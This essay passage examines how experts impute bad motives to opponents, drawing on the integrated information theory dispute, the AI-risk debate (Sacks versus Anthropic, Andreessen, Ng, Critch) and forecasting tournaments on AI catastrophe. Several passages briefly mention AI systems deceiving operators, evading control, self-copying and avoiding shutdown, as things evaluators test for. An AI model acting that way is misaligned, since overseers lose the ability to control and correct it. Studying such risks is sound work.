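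Experts' suspicions do affect what they believe. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) asked psychology researchers to judge a theory from the results of four experiments. Those who assumed *p*-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, believed the theory less. This is sensible, because *p*-hacking produces significant results even when a theory is false. But participants believed the theory no more when the replications were preregistered, meaning that the investigators had committed to a plan beforehand, which makes *p*-hacking harder. They seem to have penalized suspected misconduct without giving credit for a safeguard against it. Similarly, Orchinik and colleagues found that describing safeguards barely affected perceived bias.

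Suspicion of a source matters least when people analyse the data themselves. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes research teams that each analysed the same data on whether religious people report higher well-being. Afterwards, 45 percent of the teams thought the hypothesis more likely than before, 10 percent thought it less likely and 45 percent had not changed their view. Before the analysis, 74 percent already thought the hypothesis likely, and the scale had only four points, so many could not raise their rating much. Most teams also found what they expected, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to findings they don't want.

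### The dispute over integrated information theory

Rival consciousness researchers have tested their theories together, but they have also attacked each other's standing as scientists. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The theory implies that some very simple systems are slightly conscious, and that a computer running a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious. A rival theory, associated with Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a "global neuronal workspace".

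Supporters of the two theories agreed with neutral researchers on an experiment and on what each theory predicted. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images. Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized as long as an image was visible. Dehaene's side predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished.

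The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. Some of each theory's predictions held, but the lasting synchronization did not appear, and the second burst was mostly absent too. At the same event, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of Tononi's theory, conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had bet that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by then. Losing the bet did not require him to give up the theory, and neither camp abandoned its own.

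In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. In their view, the experiment, whose results had not yet appeared in a journal, had tested only the theory's peripheral predictions. They also worried about the theory's implications for coma patients, abortion and claims that machines are conscious.

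Calling a theory pseudoscience is not quite the same as imputing a bad motive. The signatories could think Tononi entirely sincere, and their main complaint was about whether anyone could test his theory. But the label suggests that the theory's supporters hold it for reasons other than evidence, as an ideological attribution does, and it can have a similar effect on listeners. Someone who accepts that the theory is untestable has no reason to be impressed when one of its predictions succeeds and, to be consistent, should draw no conclusion about its core when one fails.

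The argument resumed in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. A group of critics, writing as IIT-Concerned, set out their case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Tononi and his colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, describing the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. They argued that the letter was a symptom of a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a brain performs. They were in turn attributing an ideological motive to their critics, by explaining the critics' hostility as attachment to a framework. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged researchers to move beyond both labels. *Nature* published the experiment the following month, and the researchers who ran it concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories.

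Kennedy and Pronin's conflict spiral would predict such an exchange of accusations, but it is less clear that the accusations stopped anyone from revising a belief. The researchers disagreed seriously about what would count as a test of the theory, and this could have kept them from agreeing even if they had always been polite. A published defence of a theory also does not show whether its author has privately become less confident in it. The joint experiment established a finding that both camps had to explain, but researchers outside the collaboration were not bound by the agreement behind it and could still say that the experiment had tested the wrong thing.

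### Risks without a decisive test

Ruth and Colin's dispute is more like the one over consciousness than the ones over replications. A replication measures the effect psychologists are judging, with a margin of error. Researchers cannot run many trials and count how often an AI catastrophe occurs. They can test whether a system deceives its operators or resists control, but someone then has to judge what the result implies about future systems outside the laboratory.

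Two honest experts could react very differently to an AI system evading control in a test. Suppose Ruth thinks this result is four times as likely if the risk is real, so her estimate of the risk should rise from 20 percent to 50. Colin thinks the test was so artificial that the result is only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is real, so his estimate should rise from 5 percent to about 6. Ruth thinks Colin is dismissing alarming evidence, while he thinks she is panicking over a contrived experiment. Each may think only a bad motive could explain the other's reaction, even though they react differently because of a technical judgement about the test.

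They could discover this by stating their likelihood ratios before the test, as the two camps in the consciousness experiment did with their predictions. Colin might say what result would make him triple his odds, and Ruth could then design a test that might produce it. If the test produces that result and Colin barely changes his odds, Ruth will have better grounds for suspicion than she has now.

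The psychologists' results are least informative about the effect of money on belief. Most of them could stop trusting a colleague's experiment without personal loss, while Colin's wealth depends on his company and Ruth's job depends on donors who fear AI. McDiarmid measured investment only by asking people how much they wanted a finding to hold up. A salary or a large block of shares quite possibly affects belief more than such a preference does. If so, suspicion of experts with money at stake would be more accurate in the AI dispute than in most of psychology, and suspicious people would have more reason to discount claims those experts make without showing their evidence.

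## What the parties to the AI-risk dispute say of each other

Ruth and Colin are invented, but people in the real dispute over AI accuse each other in much the same terms. Those who warn of catastrophe, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think advanced AI could escape human control. Their opponents call them "doomers". Accelerationists want faster development because they expect AI to save lives. Two of the best known are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos. Scholars of present harms, such as Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, study the damage AI already does, for example through racial bias in policing. Sceptics of rapid progress, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think any danger would arrive slowly enough for people to change course.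 AI companies build the systems, and some of their leaders also warn about the dangers.

These groups overlap. Dario Amodei warns about AI and also runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the popular picture of two camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction, as a caricature. Members of both camps want stronger rules for AI companies and support many of the same policies.

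Even an introduction to the parties can impute motives. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, sorts them into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors" and offers to decode the motives behind their language. It links the doomsayers to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Longtermism did not explain the worry of one reader, who replied that he worries because many forecasters expect human-level AI within ten years, which would make the danger urgent.

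### Charges of self-interest

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and strongly supports open-source models, listed several incentives for "doomsaying" in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He said that companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, and that entrepreneurs can impress investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also said that warnings attract attention, let people pose as saviours, and create customers for businesses that help others comply with new laws.

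Ng then says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He accuses no one by name, though he links to a report of a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of a California AI safety bill. But a reader who has just seen the list can easily apply it to the next person who warns about AI.

Andreessen went further in June 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he divided those who fear AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from. By this distinction, some people who warn about AI are sincere. But in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he says the Baptists' position is so extreme and unscientific that he will question their motives too, which he would not normally do. He therefore suspected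 them because of the position itself, together with his claim that they were already calling for violence. Ruth reasoned about Colin in a similar way, taking the strangeness of his view as evidence of a hidden motive.

Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes a post in which Andreessen calls the inner circle of AI doomers a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Andreessen was responding to an advertisement for a free month-long residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. He accused only the inner circle of self-interest, and described the movement's younger followers as people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives.

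Some scholars who study AI's present harms agree with Andreessen that talk of extinction serves large companies, although they disagree with him about most other things. Bristow and colleagues report these scholars' complaint that such talk helps companies that cause harm now to recruit staff. Schneier and Sanders argue that rules favoured by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

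People who warn of catastrophe, in turn, accuse developers of self-interest. One commenter on a post about hostility in the AI debate wrote that there will always be people ready to "screw over humanity" for eight-figure sums. Another cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Others took the remark to cover people who sincerely deceive themselves as well as liars.

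### The quarrel over Anthropic

The best-documented charge of self-interest is regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

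Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Two years earlier, Schneier and Sanders had quoted Hoffman as saying the answer was to accelerate technology, so a person's view on how fast technology should advance does not always determine whom he defends.

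A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* with claims that readers could partly check. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them use its products.

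The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic used this law to crush small start-ups, but it does less to rule out an advantage over medium-sized rivals. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 2 percent of its revenue on it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would spend about 0.14 percent. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that buy access to Claude usually don't train competing models, so Anthropic could want more customers and fewer competitors.

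The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

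Amodei answered the charge about regulation by saying Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He also attributed his critics' opinion partly to their surroundings. Silicon Valley libertarians, he wrote, tend to think that all regulation ends in capture, while people "outside of this bubble" think it restrains corporate power. He was mildly attributing his critics' opinion to ideology, although he said both views were too simple.

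Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei replied that the cause was a lack of trust, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. A listener who suspects him of speaking in his company's interest should give that admission more weight than his defence of Anthropic's lobbying, because the admission doesn't obviously help the company.

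At one point Sacks described the disagreement without mentioning anyone's motives. He wrote that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralize. People could make progress on that disagreement without settling what Amodei hopes to gain, using evidence on how much damage a widely available model could do and how a company or government might abuse sole control of one.

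Kahn adds that even if the charge were partly true, a regulation could help its most powerful supporters and still be worth having. Large restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. To show that an AI law is bad, Sacks would have to compare the safety it adds with the competition it prevents.

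### Creeds and states of mind

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The aims of these movements include improving human beings with technology, reasoning better and doing the most good for people now or in the distant future. According to the magazine Prospect, Gebru and Torres use the term to criticize ideas they find deeply troubling. Bristow and colleagues report that some scholars trace all concern about extinction to eugenics, and think the influence of these movements deprives work on extinction of moral and intellectual legitimacy.

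Researchers who work on catastrophic risk call this unfair. They and some outsiders reply that the acronym merges distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who propose it believe.

Andreessen's case makes the acronym even less useful for explaining why people believe in the risk. According to Prospect, he has called himself a TESCREAList, yet he thinks fear of AI is a moral panic. If the same ideologies can accompany both opinions, they cannot by themselves explain why someone holds one and not the other. They may still explain why both groups expect AI to transform the world and give less attention to a biased welfare system.

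*Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar charge from a 2023 *Washington Post* article, in which critics say that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". It also quotes a *Nature* editorial from a week earlier that calls such claims fearmongering.

Other accusations attribute a view to a state of mind, without assuming that its holders are greedy or follow a creed. Andreessen alleges a "moral panic", which he describes as a contagion. Ng thinks praise leads some people from mild warnings to alarming ones, which they then maintain out of a wish to be consistent. Bristow and colleagues quote the claim that members of the elite fear extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

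Some of these charges come from the disagreement about the risk itself. According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the main differences between the camps is how likely they think AI is to escape control, and this affects whether they assume people who express concern are acting in good faith. Naive realism would lead people in both camps to suspect a motive behind an estimate very different from their own.

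### Charges of malice and recklessness

Andreessen came close to accusing his opponents of malice in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. Prospect quotes him as condemning people who would slow technology for embracing a nihilistic wish "for fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". His words ignore the difference between wishing for suffering and favouring a policy that would cause it. Clarke also quotes Verdon, who responded to the video residency by saying that doomers were building "psyop factories". Verdon called this evil and said that the anxiety it caused would do more harm than AI products.

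In his own essay, Clarke makes the same kind of charge against accelerationists. He calls accelerationism "vaguely psychopathic", although he says he would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose. He thinks AI will cause many deaths even if it goes well, and says that accelerationists must know this, whether or not they admit it, and so implicitly approve. But accelerationists may not believe his forecast. Clarke assumes that his opponents know what he thinks he knows, which is another example of the curse of knowledge.

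In a February 2026 post directed at the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, Yudkowsky wrote that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Andrew Critch, a researcher who also worries about extinction, cites this in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* and says he doubts that they would. Commenters on his post then argued about what to call people who build very powerful AI. Some called them enemies with whom no compromise was possible. One thought "mass manslaughterer" was more accurate than "mass murderer", which implies an intent to kill rather than recklessness.

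Quotations show that some people impute bad motives to their opponents, but not how common this is. Angry posts spread further than patient ones, and journalists have more reason to repeat them, so they are more likely to be quoted. Critch guesses, mostly from private and semi-private conversations, that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree. Measuring the frequency would require independent readers to count how often writers impute motives in a random sample of what each group publishes.

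### Which charges people can check

Many of these accusations combine a claim about conduct with a claim about what someone privately wants or believes. The table separates the two.

| Charge | What records could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulators | Which laws it supported, whom they exempt, how much it spends on lobbying | Why it supported them |
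| Warnings of doom are a grift | Who pays the groups and how much their leaders earn | Whether the leaders believe the warnings |
| A creed produces the warnings | Which movements a person belongs to | Whether the person would fear AI without them |
| Developers gamble with lives for money | Their pay, their shares, any safety tests they skipped | Whether they think the gamble is a bad one |
| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | Public concern, research grants, time in parliamentary hearings | Whether anyone intended this |
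| AI leaders would discard politicians if they could | Past dealings with governments | What they would do with far more power |

Evidence about conduct can make a claim about motives more or less likely. If Anthropic had fought the $500 million exemption, Sacks's charge would be much stronger. But Sacks and Andreessen also have interests, since they are venture capitalists and investors in start-ups may lose money if regulation is strict. A reader who discounts Amodei's statements because of what he owns should discount theirs for the same reason, so the text of the law is better evidence than what any of them says.

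### Testing the charge of distraction

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms can be tested without knowing anyone's motives, unlike most of the others. It became prominent after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Scholars of present harms objected that the letter focused too much on speculative dangers and disregarded the harm AI companies were already causing.

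Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

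Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, participants who read about extinction should have rated those risks lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups, with values in the last column corrected for the large number of tests.

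| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment and scale | Difference | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | <.01 | <.01 |
| Capability | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | .02 | .22 |
| Capability | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | .27 | .56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | .03 | .37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | .59 | .71 |
| Impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | <.01 | .051 |
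| Impact | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | .45 | .67 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one the charge predicts. The exception, in the second experiment, just misses significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's result implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely to be typical. The headlines about existential threats did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the third experiment, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

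This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes the public less worried about present harms. But Bristow and colleagues report that critics also complain about money, regulators' attention and the careers of young researchers. Readers can worry about two things at once, but a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee has limited hours. Testing these other versions of the charge would require records of grants and hearings over several years. An experiment in which people spend a few minutes with five headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage.

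When Hoes announced the result online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, whose author takes existential risk seriously, calls her phrase obnoxious and says that any bias she had ran against the finding. He still accepted the finding, treating it as a statement against interest. That is sensible, although the finding was easy for him to accept because it supported his side.

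### Moral opposition to AI

People who think using AI is wrong might more readily impute bad motives to their opponents, since someone who promotes something wrong looks like a bad person. In their working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues studied how far people oppose AI on moral grounds. They first analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

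They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that suggested a moral conviction, indicating that their view applied everywhere and did not depend on the consequences or on how much AI people used. Yet those with the strongest moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. The researchers contacted participants again 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which AI could help. People whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 percent less.

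Attitudes to the various uses of AI were closely related, and a single underlying factor described them best. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* took this as support for the idea that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. But a general distrust of AI companies might produce the same pattern, since it would lower people's opinion of all their products.

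The research concerns people's attitudes to using AI, not the probability of a catastrophe or the motives of opponents. Someone who opposes AI art on principle may still readily revise their view of the chance that AI escapes human control. Supporters of AI can hold moral convictions too, as Andreessen's manifesto shows. People can also easily turn a finding like this into a new psychological charge against their opponents. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Michael Inzlicht, who supervised the research, introduced an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) by saying that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone praises AI. Lewis's complaint about Bulverism applies here, since these people's practical objections could still be correct.

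### Whether to say it aloud

Critch's argument against promoting enmity applies even if the accusations are true. A speaker who believes that two leaders hate each other can still choose how often to say so, and to whom. Critch distinguishes conflict, in which people may still look for a solution that suits both sides, from enmity, in which they generally don't. If Alice believes that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants, she has no reason to look for a deal with him. Critch thinks that telling powerful people they are enemies makes this belief more common, and that AI makes the resulting conflict more dangerous. He is mainly concerned with willingness to negotiate. His causal account is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

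Several commenters replied that silence can also do harm. One gave the example of Altman and Amodei, whose rivalry he thought went well beyond ordinary competition. Officials who plan international agreements often assume that the heads of AI companies can work together. If they can't, people who know this but keep quiet to avoid promoting enmity leave the officials with a bad plan. Similarly, if money or loyalty distorts what people say about AI, forbidding any mention of it makes the debate less accurate. Participants can give less offence by also naming the pressures on their own side. For example, people who have warned of doom for years want to be proved right, though many would also love to be told that AI is safe.

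Another objection is that enmity can be one-sided. If developers already treat the public as an obstacle, warning the public may protect it. One commenter compared developers to a scientist who performs deadly experiments on people without their consent, and said that such a person has to be stopped rather than bargained with. Others answered that this confuses doing harm with being someone who wants to do harm. They expected developers who were called evil to stop listening, and perhaps to behave worse. The first commenter replied that he wasn't talking to developers, because any who resigned would be replaced. He thought someone had to stop them all, but was deliberately vague about how.

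Much of this disagreement depends on the intended audience. Calling developers murderers might rally voters but make developers harder to persuade, and a campaigner who has given up on persuading developers will consider only the first effect. Nobody in the discussion had measured either effect. Accusations can also hide the speaker's real reasons from every audience. Suppose Ruth says that Colin is selfishly gambling with everyone's life. Her main reason for opposing him might be that she gives great weight to future generations, while Colin gives more weight to people who are ill now and might benefit from faster research. If she mentions only his selfishness, neither he nor the voters will learn what he and Ruth disagree about.

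Ng says that understanding people's motives helps him empathize with them and predict what they will do, but that arguments about the issues should carry the most weight. He also encourages people to state their motives openly, as he does with his support for open source.

Openly hostile critics may still be right, and their hostility may be little evidence of how good their case is. People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to found organizations, raise money and prepare careful answers to objections, while people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to get involved unless they are angry, politically opposed or amused. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 well-informed doubters, 900 have no strong feelings about the people who warn of doom and 100 detest them. If 2 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second each write a rebuttal, 18 rebuttals will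 be calm and 40 hostile, so the hostile 10 percent of doubters will produce 69 percent of the rebuttals.

Polite warnings and rude rebuttals therefore do not show that the warnings are true. This difference in tone may shrink as regulation begins to threaten profits, because companies and investors will then have a reason to pay for calm, well-prepared rebuttals, and their opponents a reason to question the funding.

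## Whether the parties to the AI-risk dispute revise their views

If imputing bad motives stops people from revising their views, the AI experts who think worst of their opponents should revise least when everyone sees the same evidence. Experts who argue civilly should also move closer together, since they have less suspicion to overcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has come closest to testing the second prediction.

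### The 2022 persuasion tournament

As background to a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events in many fields, worked together to forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent.

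The superforecasters and the experts often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced systems that had reached that standard. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a brief reference entry, reports that a September 2025 check found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that had since occurred.

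People this surprised have a reason to revise something, but not necessarily their estimate of the danger. Suppose Colin gave a test result a 10 percent chance, Ruth gave it 30 percent, and it happened. Someone who had no opinion about which of them understands the speed of AI progress should now favour Ruth by three to one. Colin could admit this and still think people will keep control of whatever arrives. The accuracy check therefore shows which forecasters should have changed their expectations about progress, but not how much they should have changed their estimates of extinction risk.

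### Eight weeks of moderated argument

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They found 11 concerned participants mostly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and expected each to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent.

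The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Both sides argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

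The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics: start | Sceptics: end | Concerned: start | Concerned: end |
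|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9. On the log-odds scale that Hill used to score revision, it shrank by only 8 percent. The median concerned participant's odds were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and 208 times at the end.

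Even these revisions had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while one only corrected a typing error.

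Even open-minded sceptics were unlikely to move far. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she now says 0.1 percent, she can give at most a 10 percent chance to later estimating 1 percent or higher, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. An ideal reasoner who started at the median sceptic's estimate would therefore probably have ended near it, so the sceptics' lack of movement is poor evidence that anything was blocking revision.

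### What the participants thought of each other

The participants seem to have got on fairly well. Moderators had to step in only a few times, when exchanges became combative. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the sceptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These group totals don't show whether the dissatisfied participants revised less than the others.

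Each group could also state the other's case. Concerned participants accurately reported the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics reported the concerned participants' arguments that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue human aims and that competition tempts developers to be careless.

Some imputation of motives still remained. One sceptic wrote that the concerned side spends "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". This resembles Colin's ideological charge against Ruth's circle, and it doesn't accuse anyone of lying or wanting money.

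Distrust of other people's judgement was more important. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if at least three of five well-known researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Concerned participants said they would become much less worried, and one would have lowered an estimate of 30 percent to 15. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their estimates. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

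Conversely, of the near-term developments on the list, superforecasters becoming worried would have been the most informative to the median sceptic, but it would have mattered much less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Each group thought the other might change its mind for bad reasons.

This is an example of discounting a source without attributing a bad motive to it. The sceptic who ignored the alignment researchers doubted how they reason, but may have thought they were perfectly honest.

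### What kept the two sides apart

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 tests of the disagreement, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The test best at narrowing the gap was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

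Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at about 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if they did not. Blake's would be 0.22 percent in the first case and 0.196 percent in the second. Yael's odds would be 1.8 times as high if the abilities were found as if they were not, and Blake's only 1.1 times as high. The gap between their estimates would widen if testers found the abilities and narrow if they did not. Averaged over both possibilities, the answer would close about 5 percent of their disagreement.

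Other sceptics expected to react more strongly. The median sceptic's estimate would be 1 percent after the alarming result and 0.1 percent after the reassuring one. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their views. This suggests they were still open to evidence, although people may be wrong about what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments were responding.

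People on the same side could also interpret evidence in opposite ways. Asked about a year of economic growth above 15 percent by 2070, ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. If allies can disagree this much about what a fact implies, Ruth doesn't need to assume Colin has a bad motive to explain why he disagrees with her.

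The two groups disagreed less about the distant future than about this century. The table gives median forecasts. The "very bad outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
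| A very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A very bad outcome from AI, 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A very bad outcome from AI, 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| A very bad outcome from AI at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Someone who hears only that a sceptic puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent may conclude that the sceptic is complacent or has been paid to say so. But the sceptic may expect AI to do terrible harm after 2100. Several sceptics also thought their own figures were worryingly high.

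The two sides' forecasts reflected different habits of reasoning. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and noted that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and argued that many separate things would have to go right for people to survive. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will live safely alongside something cleverer than themselves.

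Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups reason differently. They suggest professional training, personality and social incentives, among other causes, so their results don't rule out that people's circumstances shape their views.

### What follows from limited convergence

Civil, well-informed people barely converged, which shows that a large disagreement about AI can persist without much ill will. Persistence alone is therefore not a sign that either side suspects the other's motives. But the evidence does not fully rule out the possibility that malice keeps the two sides apart.

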